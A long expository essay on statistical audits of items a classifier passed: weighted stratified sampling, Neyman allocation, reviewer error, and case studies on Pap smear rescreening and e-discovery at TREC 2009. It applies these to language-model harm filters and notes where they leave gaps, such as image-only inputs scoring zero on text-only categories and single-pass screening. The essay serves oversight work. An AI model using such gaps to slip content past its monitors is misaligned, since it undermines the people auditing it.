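# Auditing the outputs a classifier did not flag: sampling by score and reweighting

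## What is being estimated, and how a weighted sample estimates it

Auditing the unflagged outputs of a classifier means reviewing a sample of the items that an automatic screen let through, to learn how many it should have stopped. The screen may be a laboratory reading of cervical smears, a program that picks out documents for a lawsuit, or a filter on the answers of a language model. Items that the screen stops usually get further attention, but those it passes get little or none, so its misses go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Misses also tend to be rare among a very large number of passed items. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, survey statisticians worked out how to sample such populations on a small budget. The auditor reviews a larger share of the items that look most likely to be misses, then weights every reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that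 reviewing more of the likely misses does not distort the estimated total.

### The unflagged pile

A harm filter is a classifier that flags text going into or coming out of a language model if it seems to break a policy. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to one such filter, says that each text or image gets a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories of harm (harassment, self-harm, advice on illicit acts and so on), along with a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the category applies. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film is flagged for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. The other eleven scores are all below 0.003.

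That number is the score, and the filter flags any item whose score is at or above the threshold. An unflagged output is one that scored below it. If a correct review would call an unflagged output a failure, it is a missed failure (the older term is false negative). Someone looking for missed graphic violence would sensibly check frames that scored 0.38 before those that scored 0.003. Most of what follows is about how strongly to favor the higher scores.

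Every filter of this kind misses some harmful outputs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures for text from the model's release in September 2024, ranging by category from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises across all thresholds how well a filter catches harmful items without flagging harmless ones. A perfect filter would score 1, so no threshold cleanly separates harmful from harmless text in any category. But these figures come from test sets that people had already labelled, and they give an operator little idea of how many harmful outputs the filter missed last month, in traffic where harm is rarer and may look different.

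The set of unflagged exchanges is also very large. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the production version of an Anthropic filter refuses 0.05% of traffic, so about 999,500 of every million exchanges go through. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage arrangement in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only what the first flagged. This saves a good deal of compute, but an exchange that the first classifier wrongly passes is not checked again.

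The obvious audit is to draw a few thousand unflagged outputs uniformly at random and have people read them. When misses are common, even a small uniform sample is enough. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a study of posts by AI agents that sometimes reveal details about the agents' owners, annotators read 361 posts in which a language-model classifier had found no disclosure. They found 6 genuine disclosures, or 1.7%. If instead one unflagged output in 2,600 were a failure, which is still a lot of harm in a system with millions of users, reviewers reading 361 outputs would find 0.14 failures on average. Reviewers reading 3,000 would find about one on average, and in roughly a third of such audits they would find none.

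Let $N$ be the number of unflagged outputs and $T$ the number of missed failures among them. The audit estimates $T$. The share of unflagged outputs that are failures is $T/N$. Most statisticians define the false negative rate as the share of all failures that the filter missed, so its denominator is $T$ plus the failures that the filter caught. With a million unflagged outputs, 380 missed failures and 620 correctly flagged failures, $T/N$ is 0.038% and the false negative rate is 38%, a thousand times as large. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* uses the name "false negative rate" for its 6 in 361, which is a share of unflagged posts. The paper then uses the number correctly, reclassifying each unflagged post as a disclosure with probability 1.7%. But a reader who assumed the usual definition would think that the classifier caught 98% of all disclosures, which cannot be determined from the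 361 posts.

### Inclusion probabilities and weights

The inclusion probability of an output, $\pi_i$, is the chance that it enters the audit sample. The auditor can set it higher for some outputs than for others, as long as the sample is drawn at random with these probabilities and they are recorded at the time of the draw. The weight of the output is $1/\pi_i$. For example, if low-scoring outputs each have a 1 in 900 chance of entering the sample, each one sampled represents 900 outputs.

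Most audits set these probabilities by stratum. Before sampling, the auditor divides the pile into groups, called strata, so that every output belongs to exactly one. A stratum might be the outputs with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, or those that touch on weapons. If a filter gives each output 13 scores, the auditor can form the groups in more than one way, since an output can be close to the threshold in one category and far from it in the rest. The choice affects how precise the estimate is, but not whether it is right on average.

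Let $y_i$ be 1 if output $i$ is a failure and 0 if it is not, so that $T$ is the sum of all the $y_i$. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed the estimator that now carries their names:

$$\hat T = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In an audit for failures, this estimate is the sum of the weights of the failures found. If all the inclusion probabilities are the same, it equals the share of failures in the sample multiplied by the size of the pile, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* points out. The chapter also proves that the inclusion probabilities add up to the expected sample size. An auditor whose budget fixes that size can therefore raise one output's probability only by lowering those of others.

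The proof that the estimator is right on average takes two lines. Let $I_i$ be 1 if output $i$ enters the sample and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $I_i$ over repeated draws is $\pi_i$. Then

$$\hat T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

$$E[\hat T] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i = T.$$

The cancellation requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero. Strictly, only the failures need a positive chance of being sampled, but nobody knows in advance which outputs those are. The proof does not use the score, so an auditor could build strata from purely random scores and still have an unbiased estimator, meaning one whose average over repeated audits equals the true total.

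Seven categories in OpenAI's filter, including hate and harassment, handle only text, and OpenAI warns developers that an image sent without text scores 0 in each of them. A hateful picture sent without text therefore ranks at the bottom for hate. If the auditor gives outputs at the bottom a small positive chance of selection, the weighted sample counts these pictures in full on average, because each one selected carries a large weight. If the auditor samples strictly in proportion to the hate score, these pictures have no chance of selection, and reviewing more outputs will not reveal them.

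A good score makes the estimate more precise. Einbeck, Augustin and Singer (2007), in *Smoothing, sampling, Basu's elephants*, restate a condition from the original paper: the estimator has zero variance if each item's inclusion probability is proportional to the item's own value. For failures, that would mean giving harmless outputs no chance of selection and every failure an equal chance, which requires already knowing which outputs are failures. The score is a guess at $y_i$ that is available for every output before anyone reads it, and a better guess can bring the auditor closer to that condition.

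The statistician D. Basu showed in a 1971 fable that a weighted estimate can be useless when the inclusion probabilities are unrelated to the values. *The Circus Example* tells of a circus owner who needs the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh one, Sambo, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on a random draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The draw selects Sambo, who weighs $y$, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is $100y/99$, barely more than the weight of one elephant. If the draw had selected the big elephant Jumbo, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates average to the true total over all possible draws, but no single draw gives a usable number.

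An audit of a filter would sample more than one output, but a low-scoring output that turns out to be a failure still inflates the estimate as Jumbo would have, on a smaller scale, because it had a small chance of being sampled and so gets a large weight.

### Variance, and how to split the budget

Suppose that stratum $h$ holds $N_h$ outputs, that a share $p_h$ of them are failures, and that the auditor reviews $n_h$ of them at random. Each output in the stratum then has inclusion probability $n_h/N_h$ and weight $N_h/n_h$. The variance of the estimated total is

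$$V(\hat T) = \sum_h \frac{N_h^2\, p_h (1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

A single yes-or-no review has variance $p_h(1-p_h)$. Averaging over $n_h$ reviews divides this by $n_h$, and scaling the average up to a total for $N_h$ outputs multiplies it by $N_h^2$. The draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add. The square root of the sum is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated audits. *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (Ghojogh, Ghojogh and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller formula that multiplies each term by $1 - n_h/N_h$, because sampling without replacement uses up the stratum. This factor is close to 1 when an audit reviews a small part of a large pile.

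One way to choose the $n_h$ is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the pile. Ghojogh and colleagues' proof that stratified sampling always improves on a simple random sample covers only this allocation, and the claim is false for other splits. In *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, Kumar and Raj form strata from a classifier's scores to estimate its accuracy, and show that the gain from proportional allocation depends on how much the rates differ between strata. There is no gain if all the rates are the same, and almost none if failures are rare in every stratum, because the rates then differ by at most a few percentage points.

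Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, found the split that makes the variance as small as possible. One further review in stratum $h$ lowers the variance by about $N_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. If this saving were larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor could gain by moving a review from the second to the first. At the best split it is therefore the same everywhere, which gives

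$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

This is Neyman allocation. A stratum gets more reviews if it is larger or if its outputs are a more even mix of failures and harmless outputs. When failures are rare, $1-p_h$ is close to 1, so the sampling rate $n_h/N_h$ rises with the square root of the failure rate, a rule that comes up again in the YouTube case. The statistician Arthur Bowley had held that every unit should have an equal chance of selection, and the historical survey *Sample survey theory and methods* credits Neyman with relaxing that condition. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) notes that people keep rediscovering the rule in new settings. The post also divides each stratum's allocation by the cost of an observation there. With a fixed budget, the argument above divides by the square root of the cost instead, but in most content audits all reviews cost about the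 same, so the term drops out.

Two of Neyman's warnings apply to sampling unflagged outputs. His example was an inquiry into the Polish working class, in which workers might make up 60% of the people in one group of districts and 5% in another. He advised against routinely skipping the second group, because a large group with few workers per district can contain as many workers in total as a small dense one, and their family circumstances may be quite different. Similarly, low-scoring outputs have few failures per thousand, but there are so many of these outputs that their failures can add up, and those failures may be of a different kind. Neyman also warned that adjusting the sample sizes wrongly can make the variance larger than it would be under proportional sampling. When little is known about the strata, he thought proportional sampling was the best available advice.

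The formula requires the rates that the audit is meant to find, so the auditor knows little about them at the start. Kumar and Raj therefore label a few items in every stratum as a pilot, estimate the rates, and split the remaining budget accordingly. They note that a small pilot gives poor estimates and so a poor split, while a large one divides most of the budget equally among the strata before the formula is applied. They prefer to start with a small pilot and recalculate the split after each new batch of labels. They report variances more than 65% below those of random sampling in several cases, and in some cases a 60% cut in the labels needed to estimate accuracy to within 1%.

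Those results are for classifier accuracy, where errors are usually frequent enough for a small pilot sample to include a few. I don't expect the procedure to work unchanged for very rare failures.

If one low-scoring output in 10,000 is a failure, a pilot of 100 such outputs will contain no failures about 99% of the time. The estimated failure rate and variance are then both zero, so the formula assigns the stratum no further reviews, even though it may be the largest source of error in the audit. A sensible auditor sets a minimum assumed failure rate for every stratum, based on past audits or caution, and accepts that the resulting split of reviews will be only roughly optimal.

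### A million outputs and 3,000 reviews

In this example, 1,000,000 unflagged outputs fall into three score bands. The 10,000 nearest the threshold contain 200 failures, a rate of 2%. The 90,000 in the middle contain 90, or one in 1,000. The 900,000 with low scores contain another 90, or one in 10,000. There are 380 failures in total, and the auditor can review 3,000 outputs.

| Design | Reviews near threshold | Reviews in middle | Reviews of low scores | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
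|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 30 | about 270 | about 2,700 | 1.1 | 356 |
| Proportional | 30 | 270 | 2,700 | 1.1 | 354 |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.1 | 302 |
| Neyman | 317 | 644 | 2,039 | 7.2 | 242 |
| Mostly near threshold | 2,500 | 400 | 100 | 50.4 | 912 |

At the overall failure rate of 0.00038, a uniform sample of 3,000 reviews contains 3,000 × 0.00038 = 1.14 failures on average, and the standard error of the estimated total is 1,000,000 × √(0.00038 × 0.99962 / 3,000), or about 356. Fixing the number of reviews per stratum in advance at 30, 270 and 2,700 lowers the standard error only to 354, because proportional allocation helps very little when failures are rare.

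For the equal split the three variance terms are

- near the threshold: 10,000² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 = 1,960
- in the middle: 90,000² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 1,000 ≈ 8,092
- low scores: 900,000² × 0.0001 × 0.9999 / 1,000 ≈ 80,992

The bands' variances add up to about 91,044, which gives a standard error of about 302. Most of that variance (89%) comes from the low-scoring band, which contributes only 0.1 failures on average. The band near the threshold contributes 20 of the 21 failures but only 2% of the variance.

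For Neyman allocation, the products $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ are 1,400, about 2,845 and about 9,000, which sum to about 13,244. Dividing 3,000 reviews in those proportions gives 317, 644 and 2,039. The standard error is 13,244 / √3,000, or about 242. An output near the threshold is 200 times as likely to be a failure as a low-scoring one. It is 14 times as likely to be sampled under Neyman allocation, and 90 times as likely under the equal split. A uniform audit would need about 6,500 reviews to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 3,000.

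So the equal split finds three times as many failures as Neyman allocation but estimates their number less well. The design in the last row of the table finds 50 failures, but its standard error is more than two and a half times that of a uniform sample. An operator who wants examples, to retrain the filter or to see what sort of text gets past it, should review outputs near the threshold. One who has to report how much harm gets through should use most of the review budget on outputs that will almost all prove harmless. Many operators want both, and some splits serve both purposes fairly well. Reviewing 1,000 outputs near the threshold, 500 in the middle and 1,500 with low scores finds 20.7 failures, with a standard error of 269. That is less than half a failure fewer than the equal split finds, and the estimate is clearly better. These comparisons depend on where the failures are, and the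 designs rank differently if most of the 380 failures move into the low-scoring band, as the case of harm filters shows.

Weighting makes a small audit of rare failures more efficient, but all of these estimates are still imprecise. Even the smallest standard error in the table is nearly two thirds of the total. Reducing it to a quarter of the total, about 95, would take roughly 19,000 reviews under Neyman allocation.

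The standard error also doesn't show how skewed the estimates are. Under the equal split, a low-scoring failure carries a weight of 900, and nine audits in ten find none. The estimates average 290 in those audits and about 1,235 in the rest. The overall average equals the true total of 380, as the proof requires, but about 73% of the estimates fall below it.

### Four faults that people call bias

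Critics who call an audit biased may mean any of four things. Two are bias in the statistical sense, a gap between the true total and the average estimate over repeated audits. A larger sample drawn and reviewed in the same way does not change that gap. The other two concern how much the estimates vary between audits and how the auditor reports that variation. These problems shrink as the number of failures found in every stratum grows.

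If some outputs have zero inclusion probability, meaning they cannot enter the sample, the estimate leaves out any failures they contain. If the auditor in the example spent all 3,000 reviews near the threshold, the reviewers would find about 60 failures and the estimate would be about 200, missing the other 180 failures.

The people or models who review the sampled outputs can mislabel them, and the weights scale up those mistakes along with the real failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, shows that when violations are rare, the error this adds to the estimate comes mainly from false positives, harmless items that the reviewer calls violations. In the million outputs above, a reviewer who caught every failure but also labeled one harmless output in 1,000 a failure would raise the average estimate from 380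 to about 1,380. Applying a single correction to all the outputs may not fix this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that when language models act as reviewers, their error rates are rarely the same on easy and hard material.

An estimate can be right on average but usually too low when a few audits give very large estimates that offset the small estimates from many others. In Basu's elephant example, which is the extreme case, the estimate is far below the herd's weight 99 times in 100. The equal split above is a milder case.

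Intervals are too narrow when they miss the true total more often than their stated level allows. Neyman, who introduced the term confidence interval in the same 1934 paper, required the frequency of such misses to stay within a limit chosen in advance, whatever the unknown properties of the population. The usual shortcut puts the sample's own failure rates into the variance formula and assumes a normal distribution. When failures are rare, its intervals can miss far more often than that limit allows. About a third of equal-split audits find failures only near the threshold, and the shortcut then treats the other two bands as having no failures and no uncertainty. A typical audit of this sort finds 20 failures, estimates a total of 200 and reports a 95% interval from about 113 to 287, while the true total is 380.

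## Pap smears: rechecking slides first read as negative

For a Pap smear, a clinician takes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide. A trained reader called a cytotechnologist then searches the slide under a microscope for cancer or the changes that precede it. This reader is the classifier. Slides the reader calls abnormal go to a supervisor for confirmation, but most slides called negative are not rechecked. An abnormal slide called negative is a missed failure, or miss. Readers don't score slides, so laboratories that wanted to recheck the negative slides most likely to be misses had to choose them using what they knew about the patient. Machines that could score slides came on the market in the 1990s.

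*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), distinguishes false negatives in which the reader overlooks abnormal cells on the slide from those in which the abnormal cells never reached the slide. Rescreening, which means reading a slide a second time, can catch only the first kind.

### The 10% rule

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, after heavy press coverage of poor work in laboratories that read Pap smears. The CLIA cytology rules, still in force in August 2026 (eCFR, 42 CFR 493.1274), require each laboratory to review slides from at least 10% of the cases its readers called negative. The laboratory must select cases at random from its total caseload, include some from patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer, and finish the review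 before it reports the results. When a patient is newly diagnosed with a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also recheck any of that patient's negative slides from the previous five years that it still has.

The rule sets no sampling rate for high-risk patients and does not mention weights. If a laboratory pools all its rechecked slides and reports the raw share of misses, the figure will therefore depend on how many high-risk cases it included. At one state laboratory, according to CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, misses made up 0.7% of a random sample of negatives, 1.5% of negatives from a high-risk population, and 13.6% of negatives from the five years before a diagnosis of a high-grade lesion or cancer.

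The CDC report calculates the false negative rate in the usual way, as the share of abnormal slides that readers missed. In its example, readers find 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 turns up five more, so the rate is 5/25, or 20%. According to the report, a rate above 20% may point to a problem, and manual reading can achieve about 5% at best. Published rates range from under 1% to 93%, according to the appendix, partly because some researchers reported misses as a share of the negative slides instead.

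A laboratory can oversample high-risk patients and still estimate its false negative rate if it corrects for the oversampling afterwards. The report's claim that only random rescreening can give this rate is true only of raw counts. *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998) describes a suitable design. The laboratory sorted 11 clinics and other sources by how often their slides were abnormal. It then rescreened every negative from sources where more than 20% of slides were abnormal, and 5% of the negatives from the rest. The false negative fraction was 5.9% in the targeted groups, compared with 3% in a random 10% of all negatives. The study used this design only to find more misses, but the design also gives an unbiased weighted total if the laboratory drew the 5% at random. Each slide in the 5% then has a weight of 20, and each slide from a high-risk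 source has a weight of 1.

### Scoring every negative slide

According to the CDC report, rescreening finds a precancerous lesion or cancer on fewer than 1% of slides first read as negative. A laboratory with 15,000 negative slides a year would find fewer than 15 such slides by rescreening a random 10% of them.

The AutoPap 300 QC, made by NeoPath of Redmond, Washington, was meant to improve on that. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in September 1995, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. The machine examined every negative slide and scored how likely it was to be abnormal. According to Nuovo, Melnikow and Howell's *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening*, the algorithm used features such as the cells' shape and optical density, and it typically did not show the reader which cells looked suspicious. People then rescreened the slides above a preset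 cut-off, roughly the top tenth of scores. Laboratories have since moved to computer-assisted first reading of slides prepared from liquid samples (FDA, *THINPREP (R) IMAGING SYSTEM*) and to tests for the human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer (FDA, *COBAS HPV TEST*).

The main trial of the machine as a rechecking tool ran at six centres. In *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997) took up to 150 consecutive slides first read as negative from each site each day, 14,914 in all. The machine scored every slide, and cytotechnologists rescreened every slide to establish which were really abnormal. The trial compared the highest-scoring tenth of the slides with a random tenth, about 1,490 slides each. Misses were three to five times as common in the highest-scoring tenth.

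The highest-scoring tenth of the slides held 35% of all the misses and 52% of those with at least a low-grade lesion. A random tenth would hold 10% on average, so the three-to-five-fold gain corresponds to ratios of 3.5 and 5.2. The other 65% of all misses, and 48% of the more serious ones, scored below the cut-off.

Patten worked at NeoPath. The abstracts of this trial and of the main trial of PAPNET, a rival machine, do not name a funder. I would not discount the AutoPap result much for this, because the two selection methods had equal budgets and every slide got a second reading.

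In the second part of *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials* (1997), the same team ran the machine on slides known to be abnormal and on matched negatives. Some slides came from the archives of five sites and others from current work.

| Abnormality | Archived slides in the top tenth | Current slides in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Squamous cells of uncertain significance (ASCUS) | – | 37.6% of 205 |
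| Glandular cells of uncertain significance (AGUS) | 33.7% of 243 | 27.3% of 22 |
| Low-grade lesion (LSIL) | 57% of 412 | 53.7% of 410 |
| High-grade lesion (HSIL) | 81.6% of 385 | 80.7% of 202 |
| Carcinoma | 77.7% of 139 | 62.5% of 8 |

The score works best for high-grade lesions and worst for doubtful glandular cells. The current carcinoma figure is five of eight slides, which is compatible with a true share from about a quarter to nine tenths. The archived set is more informative, with 31 of its 139 cancers scoring below the top tenth. But these are mostly slides that a person had recognised as abnormal. The slides that people overlook may have fewer abnormal cells, which may make them harder for the machine to detect too, so the table probably overstates how well the score finds missed slides.

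The machine found a larger share of the misses in a smaller Korean study. *Clinical Experience and Sensitivity of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (Hong, Park and colleagues, 1998) compares manual and machine rescreening of 1,680 negatives. Manual rescreening found 37 misses, 23 of which (62.2%) were in the top tenth of the machine's scores. The paper reports that the machine was about eight times as good as random selection, but a random tenth would contain 3.7 of the 37 misses on average, so the ratio is 6.2. In the same laboratory's routine work, the machine helped find only 38 misses among 18,592 negatives (0.2%), compared with the roughly 250 expected from the study's results. The study's slides may have been unusual, or reviewers may have read them more closely than they read slides in routine work.

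### Gains that depend on how many slides people reviewed

The six-centre trial compared equal numbers of slides. Other reports of large gains did not, or leave the point unclear.

Marshall (1999), in *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, reported on six months of routine AutoPap use in 1997. In the preceding year, the laboratory had rescreened a random 10% of negatives along with high-risk cases. With AutoPap, after adjustment for volume, it found 2.3 times as many missed slides with cells of uncertain significance, 2.8 times as many with low-grade lesions and 5.6 times as many with high-grade lesions. But it rescreened 25% of negatives in the AutoPap period (7,965 of 31,240). If the earlier rescreening covered 10% in total, and the adjustment was for slides received rather than slides rescreened, the laboratory found about 0.9, 1.1 and 2.2 times as many misses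 per rescreened slide. AutoPap would then have helped with high-grade lesions (13 slides in the AutoPap period) and done little for the other two categories. If the high-risk cases were in addition to the 10%, AutoPap did somewhat better than this.

PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems, applied its cut-off to the cell images within each slide. Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, explain that a neural network ranked the images and stored the 128 highest, which a cytologist then viewed on a monitor. If any looked suspicious, the cytologist examined the slide itself. A cytologist therefore looked at images from every slide, but saw cells outside those 128 images only if something in the images looked suspicious.

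Koss, Sherman and colleagues, in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, ran PAPNET on 9,666 negatives that served as controls in a study of women with high-grade lesions or cancer. They found low- or high-grade lesions in 127, or 1.3%, and reported that the instrument raised the yield of quality-control rescreening 5.1 times. They compared it with historical data from several of the laboratories, not with slides rescreened by hand at the same time. The meaning of "yield" is also unclear. If it means misses per rescreened slide, the historical figure was about 0.26%, which is believable given the other random samples in the CDC appendix. If it means misses per negative slide received, the result is not impressive, because the machine examined perhaps ten times as many slides to find five times as many misses.

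Farnsworth and colleagues, who declared no ties to the supplier, used PAPNET to recheck all 54,658 negative slides from about eight months of 1995 at their Sydney laboratory. Staff reclassified 266 as abnormal. Of these, 234 had low- or high-grade lesions, which is 0.43% of the negatives and a third of the rate that Koss and colleagues reported. The total number of abnormal smears rose by 7%, while the manufacturer claimed increases of up to 30%. Biopsies confirmed 15 of the 17 slides that the PAPNET review classified as high-grade, so at least some of the additional findings mattered. The study had no random 10% group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the machine's choice of images and how much from looking at every slide.

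### When the second reader also misses

All these studies rely on people to recognise an abnormal slide the second time round. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, tested that assumption with data from a later AutoPap trial of 25,124 slides. Counting everything from ASCUS upward as abnormal, manual rescreening missed 73% of abnormal slides and found 11. Rescreening with AutoPap missed 34% and found 80. (Wilbur was also a co-author of the 1997 trials.)

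Better selection explains only part of the sevenfold rise in abnormal slides found, from 11 to 80. If each miss rate refers to the slides that people rescreened, the manual group contained about 41 abnormal slides and the AutoPap group about 121, a threefold difference. The rest of the rise comes from readers recognising 66% of the abnormal slides in the AutoPap group and 27% in the manual group, possibly because they looked harder at slides they knew a machine had picked. The groups may also have differed in size. According to FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, the record of the machine's 1998 approval for first readings, the machine sends at least 15% of slides for a second manual review, while the rule requires 10%.

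Renshaw and colleagues conclude that laboratories cannot use routine manual rescreening to calculate the false negative rate of the first reading. Random selection gives every miss a chance of review, but the reviewer may still overlook it. In the CDC report's example, rescreeners found five misses among 980 slides, which gave the laboratory a false negative rate of 20%. If they had caught only 27% of the misses, the true number would be about 18 and the rate would be 48%. The AutoPap trial's 35% has the same problem, because it is a share of only the misses that second readers recognised. The case of litigation documents examines this problem further.

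### What lies below the cut-off

The six-centre trial could count misses on both sides of the cut-off because people rescreened every slide. A laboratory using the machine as intended would rescreen only the highest-scoring tenth. Slides below the cut-off would have an inclusion probability of zero, so reweighting the reviewed slides could not estimate the misses among them.

Suppose a laboratory's readers find 400 abnormal slides in a year and call 15,000 negative, and 100 of the negatives are misses. Its false negative rate is 100/500, or 20%. If the machine performs as in the trial, the 1,500 negatives it scores highest contain 35 of the misses. A laboratory that counts only these will report a rate of 35/435, or 8%, and wrongly believe that its rate is acceptable. If it instead treats these slides as a random tenth of the negatives and multiplies by ten, it gets 350 misses and a rate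 of 47%.

An alternative is to divide the 35 by the trial's capture rate of 0.35, which recovers exactly 100, but this works only if the machine captures the same share of misses in every laboratory. In the Korean study, the same correction would have turned 23 misses into 66, when manual rescreening had found 37. The share depends on which abnormalities the readers overlook, as the table of known abnormal slides suggests, and it can change over time. If the readers began to miss more glandular abnormalities and fewer high-grade lesions, the count in the top tenth could fall while the total rose.

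A random sample from below the cut-off makes that assumption unnecessary. The following table compares several designs for this laboratory, assuming the second reader recognises every abnormal slide. The standard errors account for sampling without replacement.

| Design | Slides reviewed | Misses found, on average | Average estimate of all misses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of all negatives | 1,500 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
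| Top tenth only | 1,500 | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Half the top tenth at random, 750 from below | 1,500 | 21 | 100 | 34 |
| Whole top tenth, 500 from below | 2,000 | 37 | 100 | 41 |
| Whole top tenth, 1,500 from below | 3,000 | 42 | 100 | 23 |

Reviewing only the top tenth has no sampling error, because the same slides are reviewed every time, but the estimate is 65 too low. Adding a random sample of 500 slides from the lower nine tenths makes the estimate right on average. Each miss in that sample has a weight of 27, however, so finding two gives an estimate of 89 and finding three gives 116. About 9% of such samples contain no misses, but that result would be unlikely if the lower nine tenths contained more than about 80. Without the sample, the laboratory could not rule out several hundred.

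If a laboratory can review only 1,500 slides, I think the best design is to take 750 from each side of the cut-off. This finds twice as many misses as a random tenth, and its estimate is only slightly less precise. It finds 14 fewer misses than reviewing the top tenth alone, which matters because each miss is a patient who needs follow-up. A laboratory that can review more slides should keep the whole top tenth and add the random sample to it.

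*Evaluation of Cervical Cytology* (McCrory, Matchar and Bastian, 1999), a US government evidence report, recommended that future studies give a random sample of women with negative smears a colposcopy, a direct examination of the cervix under magnification. The sample would include women whose slides the machine had scored low. Colposcopy would not depend on a second reading, and it could also reveal abnormalities that left no cells on the slide.

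## Litigation documents: reviewer errors in thinly sampled groups

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents on a given subject, and a large company may have to search millions of emails to comply. Its lawyers use software to pick out the relevant ones. The documents the software doesn't select correspond to unflagged outputs, and any relevant documents among them correspond to failures the classifier missed. Lawyers usually measure a search by its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, which is one minus the false negative rate.

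The people who rechecked Pap smears mostly erred by overlooking abnormal slides. Reviewers of legal documents also overlook relevant ones, but calling an irrelevant document relevant can distort the estimate far more once the weights multiply the error.

### Strata defined by who retrieved what

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a public test of legal search methods at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In its interactive task, eleven teams, eight of them commercial, searched 569,034 email messages from the energy company Enron for a mock securities-fraud suit. The suit had seven document requests, called topics. For each topic, a senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, decided what counted as relevant. Teams could usually consult this lawyer for up to ten hours before submitting their lists of relevant messages.

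The organisers then divided the messages into strata by which teams had listed them. With four teams there are 16 possible combinations, from messages that all four listed to messages that none did. For any one team, the other teams' lists work as a rough score, because a message that only other teams listed is more likely to be a miss than one that no team listed.

Topic 201 asked for messages about "prepay transactions", a type of commodity deal. The table shows its main strata.

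| Messages listed by | Messages | Sampled | Weight | Judged relevant at first | Relevant after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four teams | 101 | 16 | 6.3 | 12 | 15 |
| University of Waterloo only | 479 | 77 | 6.2 | 33 | 64 |
| Clearwell only | 2,657 | 331 | 8.0 | 96 | 3 |
| University of Pittsburgh only | 1,911 | 232 | 8.2 | 17 | 2 |
| Other combinations (11) | 915 | 146 | 2 to 8 | 98 | 110 |
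| No team | 562,971 | 1,927 | 292 | 72 | 1 |

The stratum of messages that no team listed accounted for 71% of the reviews, but the organisers still sampled it far more thinly than the others. Adding up the weights of the messages still judged relevant after appeals gives an estimate of 1,524 relevant messages in the whole collection.

If that estimate is right, a uniform sample of 2,729 messages would have contained about seven relevant ones, but this sample contained 195. The estimate's standard error is about 293, compared with about 563 for the uniform sample. Nearly all of the 293 comes from the one relevant message in the stratum of messages that no team listed.

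### What one wrong verdict adds

Volunteers, mostly law students, made the first judgments on this topic. One of them marked 64% of documents relevant, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches, and seems to have misunderstood the assignment. The organisers discarded that batch of 171 messages. Because they had assigned messages to batches at random, this did not bias the rest of the sample.

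The remaining reviewers still called 72 messages relevant in the stratum that no team had listed. Teams could appeal any judgment to the Topic Authority, and after the appeals only one of the 72 counted as relevant. Each message had a weight of 292, so the other 71 had added about 20,700 messages to the estimate. The estimated total before appeals was about 22,800, fifteen times the final figure. Without the appeals, Waterloo's recall would have been 3.6% instead of 77.8%.

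Reviewers also missed some relevant messages. Among the messages that only Waterloo listed, they first judged 33 relevant, and appeals raised the count to 64. Each of these messages had a weight of about 6, so correcting the 31 omissions added only 193 to the total.

The standard error before appeals was about 2,400, for a 95% interval of roughly 18,100 to 27,600. Appeals then moved the estimate by almost nine standard errors.

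Thin sampling does not make this error larger on average. Reviewers wrongly called 3.7% of the sampled messages in this stratum relevant, and 3.7% of 562,971 is about 20,700. With twice the sample, each message would have had half the weight, but reviewers would have made about twice as many mistakes. Thin sampling does concentrate the error in fewer documents, so the estimate depends more on whether the sample happens to include a mistake. In the earlier example of a million outputs with an equal split of reviews, wrongly calling one harmless low-scoring output a failure adds 900 to the estimate, when the true total is 380.

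The other topics show how often this happened. The totals before appeals apply the track's own formula to the first judgments.

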